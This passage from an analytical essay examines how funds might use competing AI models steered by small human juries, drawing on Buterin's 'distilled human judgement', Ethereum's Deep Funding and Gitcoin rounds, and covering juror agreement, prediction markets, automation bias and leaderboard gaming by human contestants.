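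If the budget is fixed and the model has already given out all 2,000 awards, a reviewer who finds a wrongly refused applicant has nothing left to give her. With a catch rate of 60%, reviewers would find 120 of the 200 people wrongly refused, so the fund would need to hold back at least $600,000 until the review ended.

Nowak's results show how people can lose out without being refused. In a simulation with 400,000 invented households and a budget of $12 million, the system proposed aid for 109,650 of them. Of the 1,000 households with the strongest moral claim by the model's own score, only 384 received anything. The planner ranked aid packages by how much good they did per dollar, and most of the other 616 households cost more to help because they were larger. One household ranked 281st in need got nothing, while another ranked 221,544th received a small sum because its shortfall was cheap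 to close. The money ran out before the system reached the households that got nothing. The size of the effect may not carry over from invented households to a real programme, but any queue with a fixed budget can exclude people this way.

A queue can also influence the decision that follows. New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa* reports on a study of the Canadian system, where automated sorting "shapes outcomes long before an officer signs a refusal" and almost nobody outside the department can see how. If the software approves the easy cases, officers soon learn that it did not approve the files they receive. They may then treat a file's arrival as a recommendation to refuse, even though the software makes no recommendation.

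An institution can test for this by adding to the officers' queue some unmarked files that the software would have approved. If officers refuse many of these, the queue is influencing them. The institution should also record how long people wait and how many files nobody ever opens. Two full-time reviewers would need almost two years to read the example fund's 18,000 refusals, so an applicant near the end of that queue who needs this month's rent would not get it in time.

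## Letting a human jury choose among competing models

So far, people have corrected only the files they read. Vitalik Buterin's February 2025 essay, *AI as the engine, humans as the steering wheel*, proposes "distilled human judgement", in which a few careful human answers also determine which models handle the files that nobody reads. The name comes from machine learning, where developers "distil" an expensive model by training a cheaper one to imitate it. Here a group of people takes the place of the expensive model.

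### A hundred answers for a million questions

The institution starts with far more questions than people could answer, perhaps a million. Buterin's examples include how much credit each contributor to a project deserves and which posts on a social network break its rules. A jury carefully answers perhaps 100 of the questions. Anyone may submit a list of answers to all the questions, produced with a language model, by hand or in any other way. The institution then finds the blend of lists that best fits the jury's answers and uses that blend to answer every question.

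In *Distilled human judgment reifying AI alignment*, an organiser at the Ethereum Foundation explains the idea using the example of a teacher who has 1,000 assignments to mark and finishes only 100. Several models mark all 1,000, and the model whose marks best match the teacher's on those 100 sets the grades for every assignment. The people who submit models must not know which 100 the teacher marked, or they could get those right and neglect the other 900.

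In the example fund, a jury would read 100 of the 20,000 applications, which would take about 33 hours. Each competing list would contain scores for all 20,000, and the best blend of these lists would determine the 2,000 winners. The main trial of the idea is Deep Funding, which divides money among the open-source software projects that Ethereum depends on.

### The case for a simple rule and many models

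A fund could more easily give one good model clear instructions. Buterin expects that to be good enough for many purposes. His objection concerns institutions that are meant to last and that people with conflicting interests have to trust. These need what Buterin (2020), in *Credible Neutrality*, described as a design that anyone can see does not favour particular people. He gave four rules for achieving it:

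1. Do not write specific people or outcomes into the mechanism. "Anyone who mines a block gets 2 ETH" passes this test, while "Bob gets 1000 coins" fails it, even if Bob deserves them.
2. Publish the rules and let anyone verify that the institution follows them.
3. Keep the mechanism simple. With fifty interacting settings, a designer can probably find a combination that produces any result they want, but with one or two this is much harder.
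4. Do not change it too often. Each change gives the designers a new chance to help their friends, using up-to-date knowledge of what would help them.

Buterin argued in 2025 that a language model fails all four tests. Training gives it preferences about particular people and outcomes, and publishing its weights does not show outsiders what those preferences are. It is highly complex, with billions of weights, and AI is improving so fast that an institution would have to replace its model every three months. He would therefore fix a short public rule and let models compete under it, much as firms compete under stable property law. The models could then change often without any change to the rule.

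This is a good argument against making one model the constitution of a fund, but a weaker one for the neutrality of the alternative. The short rule still needs a jury, a set of questions and a formula, and whoever chooses them can favour somebody. David Gasquez's *Deep Funding*, notes by a participant in the programme, reports that the formula for combining jurors' answers greatly affected how much projects received, and recommends a clearer process for choosing it. The jury, like any human committee, would also fail most of the four tests, because it consists of specific people whose reasoning nobody can fully inspect. The scheme therefore reduces what people have to decide without removing the influence of their preferences.

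A simple rule may also be unhelpful to an applicant. If she is rejected on the basis of a blend of 30 secret lists, she can check the arithmetic but cannot learn why. Buterin himself warned in 2020 that a mechanism can be both credibly neutral and terrible.

### Scoring and blending the lists

Few people can say what percentage of the credit for Ethereum belongs to one piece of software. The Deep Funding pilots therefore asked jurors which of two projects deserved more, and how many times more. Suppose a juror says that B deserves *r* times as much as A, and a list gives them shares *x*(A) and *x*(B). The list's error on that answer is

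(log *x*(B) − log *x*(A) − log *r*)².

A list's score is the sum of these errors over all the jury's answers, and lower is better. Because the rule uses logarithms, a ratio that is too high by a factor of two adds as much to the score as one that is too low by the same factor.

In a small example, two people submit lists that divide the money among A, B and C, and a juror says that B deserves four times as much as A.

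| | A | B | C | B ÷ A | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| List 1 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 2 | 0.48 |
| List 2 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 5 | 0.05 |
| 20% list 1, 80% list 2 | 0.12 | 0.48 | 0.40 | 4 | 0 |

With natural logarithms, list 1's error is (log 2 − log 4)² = 0.48 and list 2's is (log 5 − log 4)² = 0.05. List 2 fits the juror's judgment much better, but a blend of the two fits it exactly. Buterin suggests dividing the prize money in the blend's proportions, so list 1's author would get 20%. This rewards model diversity, because list 1's author is paid for a list that errs in the opposite direction from list 2. It also removes the reason to submit copies, because two copies of list 2 would together still get 80%.

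The example also shows the limits of blending. No juror said anything about C, so it gets 40% of the money only because both lists gave it that share. A perfect fit to a single answer doesn't prove much either, since any two lists with ratios on either side of 4 have a blend that fits it. A perfect fit to 100 answers is unlikely, but a fund blending hundreds of lists could still fit the jurors' mistakes. To guard against this, the fund can hold back some of the jury's answers and test the finished blend on them.

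Squaring the errors gives careless jurors a lot of influence. If a juror answers 1,000 where a list has 2, that one answer adds 39 to the list's score, as much as 80 answers on which the list is wrong by a factor of two. *Deep Funding*, a proposal by Yeung, Lesaege and Mehta for a new version of the programme, uses Huber loss for part of it. This formula squares small errors but counts large ones only in proportion to their size.

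### Paying people to challenge an answer

A random sample of a hundred questions will rarely include a case of cheating. Buterin gives the example of a contributor who produces large amounts of impressive-looking but useless code, which might fool a model but would not fool a jury. He proposes letting anyone flag such an item, which the jury must then judge. Whoever flags it receives a reward if the jury agrees and pays a penalty if it does not. Flagged items also count towards the lists' scores, so people who build models have a reason to learn to detect this kind of cheating.

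If a challenger earns a reward *R* when the jury agrees and pays a penalty *P* when it doesn't, a challenge makes money on average when the chance of agreement is above *P* / (*R* + *P*). With a $300 reward and a $100 penalty, that threshold is 25%. Suppose jurors recognise a real cheat 60% of the time. Someone who is certain of a cheat can then expect to make $140 by reporting it. If the reward were only $100, they could expect $20, which would hardly cover the cost of collecting the evidence.

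Generous rewards create another kind of fraud, in which one person submits a bad application under a false name and a friend flags it for $300. The fund could require a deposit larger than the reward and keep it if the applicant cheats, but that would shut out the poorest applicants. A family that cannot risk the $100 penalty will not challenge anything either, so a benefits office should not run its own appeals this way.

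### Betting on what the jury would say

In an older version of the idea, people bet on the jury's verdict instead of submitting lists. Buterin's November 2024 essay *From prediction markets to info finance* credits it to the economist Robin Hanson. An institution has a trusted but slow and expensive procedure for making decisions. For each decision, it opens a prediction market where people bet on what the procedure would conclude. It runs the procedure in perhaps 0.01% of cases, chosen at random, by trading volume, or both, and uses the results to settle those bets. In the other cases, it can cancel the bets and return everyone's money.

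At that rate the example fund's jury would read two files. The other 19,998 decisions would rest on traders' expectations, and few people would study an application closely to win a few dollars. Buterin thinks AI traders solve this. In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Info Finance*, he expects that markets with as little as $10 of trading could give fairly good information, though they might need subsidies. A $10 subsidy for each of 20,000 applications would cost $200,000. The fund could pay people $30 an hour to read every file for the same money, so the markets would be worth subsidizing only if they needed less money or were more accurate than the readers.

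Yeung and colleagues designed a prediction market for Deep Funding in which traders buy tokens that pay out whatever share the jury gives a project. A trader who thinks the jury would give a project 40% can buy its token at 30 cents and expect to gain 10 cents. The token prices then set each project's share of the money. Traders can bet only on projects they know, whereas contestants had to predict a share for every project. Traders also have to back every prediction with money, which discourages them from entering many models in the hope that one wins a prize, as contestants did. Anyone who thinks a price is wrong can bet against it or pay for the jury to judge the project.

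The proposal claims that the market could be more accurate than the jury. A juror's answer is the project's true value plus some bias. If traders know who the jurors are, they will predict the bias as well, so Yeung and colleagues suggest hiding the jurors' identities until trading ends. Traders who cannot predict the bias should bet on the true value. This works for personal quirks, but it fails for a bias that most possible jurors share, because traders can predict that bias without knowing who the jurors are. For example, they can guess that a jury of programmers will favor the tools programmers use.

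Gasquez adds that entering the market early may matter more than having a good model, and that people might trade at the last minute to raise their own project's share. The example fund would be very vulnerable to such last-minute trades, because an applicant could gain $5,000 by moving a price in a market with $10 in it, while the traders who might correct the price would earn almost nothing.

### A trial with films

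Kleros, a company that builds dispute-resolution software on Ethereum, has tried the market version with real money. The jury was its chief technology officer, Clément Lesaege, who co-wrote the Deep Funding proposal. According to Kleros' *What the First Foresight Experiment Taught Us About Predicting Clément's Movie Taste* (2026), 113 people traded on how he would score 16 films relative to others he had rated. He then watched the three films with the highest market estimates, one picked at random and one he chose himself (*Demolition Man*).

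| Film | Lesaege's score | Market | ChatGPT with his history |
|---|---|---|---|
| *12 Angry Men* | 27 | 71 | 30 |
| *Bacurau* | 30 | 67 | 55 |
| *Alien* | 23 | 70 | 55 |
| *Judge Dredd* | 37 | 54 | 57 |
| *Demolition Man* | 76 | 61 | 61 |

The market was off by 32 points on average. Kleros points out that this was better than the scores on the film site Criticker (off by 38) and ChatGPT without access to Lesaege's ratings (off by 42). But guessing 50 for every film would have been off by only 22. The market's ranking was also almost the reverse of Lesaege's. Its average error of 2.4 places is the largest possible with five films, and a random order would average 1.6.

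How Kleros chose the films is part of the explanation. The highest estimates in any market are high partly by luck, and Lesaege watched three films because they had the highest estimates. Kleros also mentions that Lesaege is more likely to rate films he liked, which made it harder for each new film to compare well, and more likely to watch films he expects to enjoy. Five films are too few to condemn the method, but they show why a fund whose jury judges only the highest-priced applications should include random ones as well. Otherwise, it will misjudge how accurate its market is.

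### Is checking really easier than solving?

Buterin compares the jury's work to checking a sudoku, which is much easier than solving one. Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* draws a general rule from this difference, that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. The difference may be larger for creative work, according to *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), because producing something good and new means searching through many possibilities, while judging it does not. But without an exact check, according to the same paper, choosing outputs by judgment improves them on average without providing any guarantee.

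The comparison with sudoku fails for a simpler reason, which is that the jury doesn't check the whole winning list. Someone who checks a sudoku looks at every square, but a jury that answers 100 questions out of a million solves only those 100 problems itself and has to rely on them being typical. It saves work mainly by answering fewer questions. Asking for comparisons instead of percentages makes each answer easier, but the jurors still have to work it out.

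How far to trust each answer depends on the question. Any juror can check a tax record to see whether a household's income is below a limit, and all of them would reach the same result. Jurors may disagree much more about which of two research projects deserves money. The British grant reviewers described earlier had a correlation of only 0.24 with each other, so a model that matched one jury well might match the next one badly. Applicants also write to persuade people as well as models, and a polished application can fool both, so agreement between a juror and a model doesn't show that they are right.

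### How much a few answers reveal about a model

Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025) provide some direct evidence on whether a short test can pick out a good model in *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* They used the results of hundreds of models on standard exams to check how often a small set of questions ranked two models in the same order as the whole exam. For each set size, they found the smallest accuracy gap at which the two orders matched at least 80% of the time.

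Ten random questions from MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, could reliably separate only models that were at least 20 percentage points apart. With 250 questions, a gap of two points was enough. Clever ways of choosing the questions helped a lot with ten but hardly at all with 250. They also require knowing how earlier models did on the whole exam, which a new fund would not know. On a harder version of the exam, among 32 models of the same size, 51% of the pairs were too close for 25 questions to rank reliably.

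Two findings are more encouraging for distilled human judgement. Small sets were better at identifying the top models than at ordering the middle ones, and a blend mostly needs the top models. Rankings from sets drawn across a whole exam also held up almost as well on new questions of the same kind.

But exams have correct answers, and Yauney and colleagues did not have to deal with jurors who disagree. Good models are also hard to compare because they rarely make mistakes. Suppose one model gets 2% of the example fund's decisions wrong and another gets 4% wrong, a difference of 400 decisions. If their errors are independent, a perfect jury that reads 100 random files will rank the better model first only about 73% of the time and the worse one first about 15% of the time. Otherwise, they tie.

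The jury can learn more per file by reading files on which the lists disagree, since a file on which they all agree doesn't help it choose between them. It should also read some files on which the lists agree, because blending the lists cannot correct an error they all share.

### Learning the jury instead of the merits

Contestants win by predicting the jurors' answers, which they can do without knowing which projects are valuable. In *Model Submissions for Ethereum Deep Funding*, one entrant describes a model that needed no information about what the projects did. The entrant gave each of 45 software projects a strength score, then adjusted the scores to minimise the contest's error formula on the jurors' answers.

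This works when there are 45 projects and jurors can compare most of them. In the example fund, 100 comparisons would involve at most 200 of the 20,000 applicants, and such a model would have no basis for ranking the rest. Contestants would have to find patterns that carry over to applicants the jury never saw, and those patterns would reproduce the jury's prejudices as readily as its good sense.

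Suppose one applicant deserves twice as much as another, but jurors say she deserves three times as much because she comes from a famous university. On that answer, a list with the correct ratio has an error of 0.16, while a list that shares the jurors' prejudice has an error of zero. Asking more questions makes the prejudiced list win more reliably, because luck then has less effect on the result.

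The Kleros trial shows how much information about the judge can improve a model's predictions. ChatGPT was wrong by 42 points on average without Lesaege's past ratings and by 19 with them. This is useful for recommending films to him, since his taste is the standard, but a juror's taste is not supposed to decide grants. The fund can check whether a list merely matches the jurors' taste by giving some of the same comparisons to a second jury with names and universities removed, or by including questions whose answers it can establish from records. A list that does well with the first jury but badly on these checks probably reflects that jury's habits.

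### Who picks the jury?

*Distilled human judgment reifying AI alignment* presents it as an advantage that models gain power only by accurately predicting their operators' decisions. In its hypothetical company, executives decide some budgets, promotions and layoffs themselves, then let the models that agree with them most decide the rest. Employees could submit models too, but a model built on their view of who deserves promotion would lose to one built on the executives' view. An open market in models does little to spread power if the same few people always grade them.

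Jurors in such a scheme have far more influence than ordinary reviewers. When 100 answers guide the allocation of $10 million, each answer affects $100,000 on average, which makes a juror worth bribing. Buterin notes that experts give better answers when they can choose their own questions, but they may then favour people they know or leave some kinds of work unjudged.

Keeping jurors' identities secret helps prevent bribery, and the market design depends on it. But Gasquez complains that nothing guaranteed the diversity of Deep Funding's secret pool of jurors, and he wants jurors to be public so that they can earn a reputation. A fund could get many of the benefits of both secrecy and openness by publishing the selection rules in advance, drawing jurors by lot from everyone who qualifies, and naming them once all the lists are in. Some jurors might then avoid unpopular answers, which is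 a drawback where applicants know one another.

Gasquez also suggests letting developers, funders and users each keep their own set of weights. This would show where the groups disagree, which a single average would hide, but the organisation paying out the money would still have to choose one set or decide how to combine them.

### Asking experts for their reasons

Distilled human judgement uses only the jury's verdicts. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes a method from the company Forum AI that also tries to capture experts' reasoning. Forum AI's staff interview senior experts about concrete examples and turn what they learn into written standards. Other experts use the standards to label a set of cases, and a senior expert settles disagreements. Engineers then adjust a single AI judge until it reproduces the experts' labels, without changing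 the standards to make this easier.

The researchers tested the method on news answers written by AI models. Two experts sorted the answers' sources into six types and judged whether the answers were politically neutral. They agreed with each other at 0.83 on source types and 0.72 on neutrality, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Compared with the labels the experts settled on, the AI judge scored 0.81 on source types and 0.86 on neutrality, using a measure that combines missed cases with false alarms and where 1 is perfect.

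Goldfarb and colleagues also asked two AI coding agents to build their own judges of source quality from a short description of the task. When ranking sources, the judge built with the experts' help had a correlation of 0.76 with the experts, compared with 0.59 and 0.27 for the agents' judges. The comparison favours the company's method because the agents saw none of the experts' labels and had only one round of revision. It shows that the experts' input helped, but not whether the improvement came from the written standards or the labelled examples. Even the best judge had a correlation of only 0.37 with the experts on the overall sourcing of an answer.

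Written standards appeal to a fund mainly because people can argue with them. A refused applicant could learn which standard she failed to meet, and a critic could object to it before the next round. But the method costs much more to set up, since each new field needs its own experts and standards. It also relies on one judge, so an applicant who finds that judge's weakness has no others to get past. A fund could combine the two methods by publishing standards, having a jury apply them to a sample of applications, and letting competing models try to match the jury's decisions.

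Neither method settles who should set the standard. Goldfarb and colleagues acknowledge that a different panel of equally qualified experts might have produced different targets, which they have not yet tested. They do test whether experts agree with each other before having a machine imitate them, and they revise the standards if agreement falls below 0.67. A fund that plans to let a jury choose its models could run the same check by having two jurors separately judge the same 30 applications, which would take about 20 hours of reading. If the jurors rarely agree, the fund should revise the questions before offering a prize for predicting the answers.

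## How juries performed in Ethereum's Deep Funding rounds

Deep Funding has used real money to test whether a few jurors can steer many competing models. Its jurors compare repositories, the online folders where developers keep a project's code. Deep Funding initially planned to cover about 5,000 repositories and let the model that best matched the jury's judgments allocate $170,000.

Between December 2024 and March 2025, 51 jurors made 611 comparisons. Thirty jurors compared core Ethereum software, such as the programs that run the network. The other 21 compared the much more varied general-purpose software that the core projects use.

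### How often the jurors agreed

Sixty pairs of core projects received exactly two votes, and the two jurors chose the same project in 63% of them. Among the varied software, 28 pairs received exactly two votes, and the jurors agreed on 89% of them. The samples are small, so the 95% intervals are wide, running from about 51% to 74% for the core projects and from 73% to 96% for the varied software.

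If every comparison has a right answer and jurors err independently, agreement reveals accuracy. Two jurors who are each right with probability *p* agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

*p*² + (1 − *p*)² = 0.63,

which gives *p* ≈ 0.75. The same calculation for the varied software gives 94%. On core projects, a majority of three such jurors would be right about 84% of the time and a majority of five about 90%, so it would help to ask several jurors each question. Deep Funding mostly did not. Gasquez, who analysed the released data in *Model Submissions for Ethereum Deep Funding*, counted 321 different pairs, of which 252 had only one juror.

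Either assumption could be wrong, though. If both jurors pick the more famous project in 26% of pairs and guess in the rest, they will also agree 63% of the time (0.26 + 0.74 × 0.5). But if fame has nothing to do with merit, they will be right only half the time. A fund can't tell these two juries apart without asking some questions whose answers it already knows.

The trial's designers had argued about how long jurors should think about each pair, with suggestions ranging from five seconds to ten minutes. The median was 2.8 minutes for core projects and 1.3 minutes for other software. Jurors who took longer over core projects did not report larger or smaller differences between them, and for the other software the link was weak. This is some reason to ask jurors for more judgments and less deliberation. But the times were measured as gaps between votes, so they include typing and interruptions.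 Without right answers, nobody could check whether the slower jurors were more accurate.

### How much better is one project than another?

Allan Niemerg, who later rebuilt the jurors' software, re-examined the trial in *Lessons from Building Verdict*. He found that jurors disagreed 40% of the time about which project should rank higher, close to the earlier figure for core projects. Their estimates of how much more the better project was worth were harder to reconcile. The median estimate was five times as much, but the median ratio was only 1.8 in the weights that best fitted all the answers.

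Niemerg concludes that jurors overstated differences roughly threefold. Much of that apparent overstatement could instead come from jurors disagreeing about which project ranks higher. By the same formula as before, jurors who disagree 40% of the time are each right about 72% of the time. If they all answer "five times" but 28% name the wrong project, their answers partly cancel out, and averaging them on a logarithmic scale gives a ratio of about 2. The jurors would then appear to exaggerate even if the true ratio were always 5.

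Jurors seem to be better at ranking projects than at estimating how much more one is worth than another. Gasquez found no juror who preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. But he did find inconsistent ratios, such as answers that valued A at three times B and B at twice C, yet A at only twice C instead of six times.

Extreme answers did the most damage. One juror rated Solidity, the main programming language for Ethereum applications, 999 times as valuable as Remix, a tool for writing programs in it. Combined with the other jurors' answers, this rating gave Solidity about a quarter of the funding. Solidity might have received a large share anyway, but the software never showed jurors the effect of their answers, so this juror may not have intended the result.

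Gasquez measured this kind of influence by removing jurors one at a time and recalculating the weights. Removing one juror's 17 answers, 4.2% of Gasquez's data, changed the weights by 34% on average. Removing any other juror changed them by no more than about 5%. Huber loss, a formula meant to limit the effect of large errors, did not fully solve the problem. In his notes on the pilot, Gasquez reports that under this formula the repository of proposals for changing Ethereum got 30% of the total, which jurors did not find reasonable. A fund could prevent the worst cases more simply by refusing factors above, say, 20 unless a second juror confirms them.

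Accounts of the trial give different numbers of comparisons. Jurors had made 611 by the end of March 2025. Niemerg counts about 650, from 45 jurors over nine months, and the organisers later reported 700. A contestant found only 407. An organiser explained that 628 were public, of which 407 were for training and public scoring and the rest had decided the final ranking. More were still in reserve. The agreement rates therefore come from overlapping but different sets of answers, and small differences between them mean little.

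### Models that predicted jurors and donors

The trial finished in late 2025 with 45 repositories instead of the planned 5,000. *Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round*, an update on the trial, reports that contestants submitted 30 entries and that the organisers used the winner's weights to divide the money. The update does not give the total or how much each project received.

The organisers also ran a prediction market on the jury's answers, in which traders staked more than $10,000. The organisers put in about $44,000 so that traders would have something to trade against, and got back about $38,000. Ten model builders received money to trade with, of whom five made a profit and three a small loss. The organisers took this as good news for a system that rewards accuracy, but some of the traders' profits presumably came from the roughly $6,000 the organisers lost, so it is not very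 impressive that more builders won than lost.

Gasquez's own entry raises the question of what the jury added. He calculated weights from 612 comparisons of the same projects made by nine language models. These weights led the public leaderboard for most of the contest, although they used none of the jurors' answers, and adding them did not improve the score. He also found that just fitting weights to the jurors' released answers would have earned a top-three place on that leaderboard.

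The language models and the jurors may both have recognised which projects mattered, or they may have relied on the same reputations. Either way, two very different methods scored about equally well, so the jury's answers were probably too few and too noisy to distinguish a good method from a mediocre one.

A related contest used models to predict donors' choices, without jurors. In April 2025, Gitcoin, a platform that raises money for open-source software, was about to distribute $1.5 million in its 23rd round, GG23. According to the *GG23 Predictive Funding Challenge Retrospective*, contestants had 36 hours before the round opened to predict each project's share. They submitted 11 models for $10,000 in prizes. The best model had an error of 0.016 and the worst 0.034, compared with about 0.04 for random guessing.

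Random guessing is easy to beat, however. A better test would be whether the models beat a baseline that gives every returning project its share from the previous round. The winning models relied on features such as a project's number of past donors, so they may mostly have learned which projects were already popular.

The retrospective suggests using such models to estimate awards for projects that missed a round, or to replace the real vote if fake accounts distort it. A project doing much better than predicted could also be a reason to look for fraud, though an excellent new project would also beat its prediction. An organiser with several lists to choose from could pick the one that favours their friends, which the retrospective acknowledges is an unsolved problem. One reader replied that they had seen no demand for simulated rounds and thought the real test was whether anyone would pay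 for them.

### The $350,000 round

For Gitcoin's next round, GG24, Deep Funding received $350,000 to divide among 98 repositories and their dependencies (the other software each one uses). This time market prices set the shares, and the jury's answers determine which traders profit. A repository with a 10% share is due $35,000. A second market estimates its originality, the share of the credit that belongs to its own work. If that estimate is 80%, the repository keeps $28,000 and passes on $7,000, which a third market divides among its dependencies.

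The trial's winning model helped decide which repositories could take part. The organisers carried over 44 repositories from the trial without further checks and collected 201 new candidates, from which the model chose 80. They then removed 27 that were inactive or self-described apps, and added Deep Funding's own repository. The model also set the opening prices. If the trial's jurors undervalued some kind of software, the model may have learned to do the same and excluded such projects before any new juror could see them.

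For the new round, Niemerg opened the jury to anyone with an ENS name, a readable name registered on Ethereum. Each juror had to make ten comparisons and judge the originality of three repositories. Each question took 2 to 20 minutes, so the full set required between 26 minutes and more than four hours of unpaid work. Buterin and the Ethereum Foundation publicised the software when it launched in December 2025. After about three months, roughly 50 people had logged in and 20 had finished.

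In their update, the organisers counted about 500 evaluations from 50 people. About 200 were comparisons between repositories, 50 were judgments of originality and 240 concerned dependencies. Most of the data came from people whom the programme's lead, Devansh Mehta, had contacted personally. He collected almost all the judgments on dependencies by sitting with or calling a repository's maintainers (the developers who look after it). These people knew the software well, but a jury recruited this way largely reflects one organiser's contacts. Niemerg concludes that motivation was the main obstacle, since a better interface had not brought in many more jurors.

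Whether 200 comparisons are enough depends on their purpose. According to *The Pairwise Paradigm*, an essay on methods of this kind, calculating weights directly for 50 projects might take 2,000 votes. Deep Funding aims to use about one vote for every ten projects, because the votes only choose between lists that somebody else has produced. By that standard, 200 votes are more than enough for 98 repositories.

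But the standard is too optimistic if jurors are right only 75% of the time. Suppose one model picks the better project in 80% of pairs and another in 75%, with independent errors. The jurors' mistakes would shrink the measured gap from 5 percentage points to 2.5, and over 200 comparisons the worse model would score higher about a quarter of the time.

### Three people who decide which judgments count

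Anyone could join the jury, so a committee read the comparisons and accepted only those with strong reasons, to filter out careless or dishonest answers. Its members were Mehta, Andrew Coathup and Conor Svenson, who could add others by a two-thirds vote. The organisers called this a stopgap, acknowledged that the committee "holds significant power" and asked for suggestions on its design.

Coathup and Svenson came from the Dev Tools Guild, some of whose repositories were carried over from the trial. Mehta helped run Deep Funding, whose own repository was also eligible. There is no evidence that any of them favoured these projects. But there were only about 200 comparisons between repositories, so each one affected how an average of $1,750 was allocated. A committee member could discard an unwelcome answer because its reasons seemed slightly weak, and no one would notice.

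Asking for good reasons also favours jurors who write well or have a language model write for them. A fund could reduce both problems by publishing the grounds for rejection in advance and releasing the rejected answers afterwards. It could also calculate the weights with and without the rejected answers. If one project gained a lot from the committee's choices, outsiders would then know which choices to examine.

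The market offered little protection at that stage. When the organisers wrote their update, model builders had placed only $1,500 in trades, though the prices would allocate $350,000. With so little trading, the opening prices, which came from the earlier model, matter a great deal. The organisers also admit that the amount of money they put into the market has an undue influence. Traders can hardly move the prices if it is too large, and prices swing wildly if it is too small.

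### Jurors who started from the AI's answers

Distilled human judgement needs jurors whose answers do not depend on the models they are grading. Niemerg's software made the jurors' work easier in ways that made their answers more dependent on those models.

For each comparison, jurors saw an AI-written summary of both repositories and a model's recommendation, which gave a choice, a factor and reasons. They liked the summaries more than anything else in the software, and several judged projects they might otherwise have skipped. But Niemerg had based both features on a set of weights by Gasquez, who had competed in the trial. Niemerg gave the summary-writing model each project's rank so that its language would suit that rank, and he told the recommending model to depart from the weights less than 10% of the time. Jurors may have taken the recommendation as independent support for the summaries,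 although both were based on the same ranking.

The AI had a stronger influence on how dependencies were weighted. Maintainers saw a table of their dependencies, sometimes 70 of them, with weights that an AI had already filled in. They typically corrected perhaps four to seven. In an earlier version, maintainers compared pairs from long lists that mixed vital components with trivial tools, and this produced very little data. The new version was far less tiring but increased the risk of automation bias.

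Contestants soon made use of the pre-filled weights. In *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding*, a thread where contestants describe their entries, Anas reasoned that most jurors would change only a few values, so he took these weights as his starting point. On the three repositories with published jury answers, he measured a total difference of 1.037 between the pre-filled weights and the jury's. Each repository's weights add up to 1, and moving money from one dependency to another counts twice in this total, so the jury had moved only about 17% of the money and left 83% where the AI had put it.

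Another contestant in the thread trained a model to predict the jury's corrections to the AI's weights. The AI's ranking of a dependency within its repository accounted for 60% of the model's feature importance, a measure of how much each input contributed to its predictions, so the corrections also seemed to depend mostly on the AI's ranking.

This does not prove that the jurors were careless, because the AI may have been right. Several maintainers told Niemerg that it had correctly identified their three to five most important dependencies in nearly every case. Maintainers also corrected it on things it could not have known. One gave a component more weight because of its role in future work on Ethereum. Another contestant, Ash, found that language models discounted a component called immer as easy to replace, but the jury gave it 11% of the credit for the repository that uses it.

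A fund could test how much jurors depend on the AI by changing what they see. It could show half of them a blank table, or it could swap the weights of two middling dependencies for a random half and check whether their final answers reflect the swap. The university admissions experiment described earlier used the same design. The test would cost little, but it would need more maintainers than Deep Funding managed to recruit.

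The same AI weights also set the opening prices in the market for dependencies. If a maintainer leaves a wrong weight in place, the opening price is treated as correct, and a trader who had moved it towards the true value loses money. If the AI, the market and the jury then agree, that is weak evidence that the weight is right, because they all started from the same numbers.

### Contestants who had seen the answers

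Alongside the markets, the organisers ran contests in which people submitted weights for the same repositories. One contest covered the dependencies of 83 repositories. About a week before it closed, the organisers published the jury's exact weights for three of them. Ash worked out that the public leaderboard scored entries only on those three, so anyone could improve their position by fitting them and ignoring the other 80.

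Ash's scores show how much the published weights helped. His first model, built from evidence about how each project uses its dependencies, had an error of 0.36. He then studied its mistakes on the three repositories with published weights and wrote explanations of them into a language model's instructions, which cut the error to 0.075. Two versions that treated the other 80 repositories differently received the same score. Anas copied the three published sets of weights outright.

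The contestant who predicted the jury's corrections ran a more informative test. His model's average error was 0.0029 on unseen dependencies in repositories it had partly seen, but 0.0151, about five times as large, on a repository left out of training entirely. Added up over the three repositories, the larger error comes to about 1.9, compared with the 1.037 that Anas reported for leaving the pre-filled weights unchanged. If both contestants measured error the same way, the model trained on the published answers did worse than the unchanged weights.

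The contest on the 98 main repositories had a more extreme version of the same problem. On 3 June 2026 the organisers released the jury's weights for 50 of them. One contestant, Achankun, who describes his entry in *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding*, had spent months reducing his error from 0.43 to 0.26. He then copied the 50 published weights, gave the other 48 repositories almost nothing, and reached first place with an error of about 0.00000000005. He concluded that "the best model is the jury itself". If the organisers had used his list to divide the $350,000, those 48 projects would have shared less than a cent.

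None of this was cheating, since the organisers had published the answers themselves and planned to use others for the final ranking. The contests also did not set the payments in this round. But they were partly meant to identify good model builders who should receive money to trade with, and the public leaderboard was useless for that once it rewarded copying. Publishing some answers is reasonable because contestants need examples to learn from, but the leaderboard should use different answers for scoring.

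The prizes avoided part of the problem. The organisers announced in *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding* that a committee would award $10,000 for the quality of contestants' write-ups. This gives contestants a reason to explain their methods honestly, as several did, but does not reward the most accurate predictions.

The contest on the main repositories closed on 19 June 2026, and one contestant wrote afterwards that he was still waiting for a final ranking. No final scores or payments for GG24 appear to be public. The organisers had said they would publish the evaluations and set the shares when the next round, GG25, ended. Until then, nobody can check how well the leading entries did on the hidden answers.

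### Would the organisers' remedies work?

Niemerg's main proposal is to require someone from each of the 98 repositories to complete the evaluation questions before their project can receive money. At ten comparisons each, this would yield 980 comparisons, nearly five times as many as the round collected. It would also bring in people who know the software, and Niemerg considers it fair for projects to contribute to a process that benefits them.

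These jurors would also have money at stake. The software can avoid showing people their own project in a comparison, but they could still mark down a competitor. The conflict of interest is worse for the originality questions, because Niemerg wants maintainers to evaluate their own projects. For the example repository with a 10% share, raising its originality score from 80% to 90% would let it keep another $3,500. Traders would soon expect maintainers to exaggerate and would bid up the price, which would affect the payments even though the jury does not set them directly.

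Jurors who are required to take part could also rush, and the quickest way to finish is to accept the AI's suggestions. A safer version would require maintainers to judge only their dependencies and projects unlike their own, and would include some comparisons that several disinterested jurors have already made. Maintainers whose answers differ sharply from those jurors' answers could then explain why.

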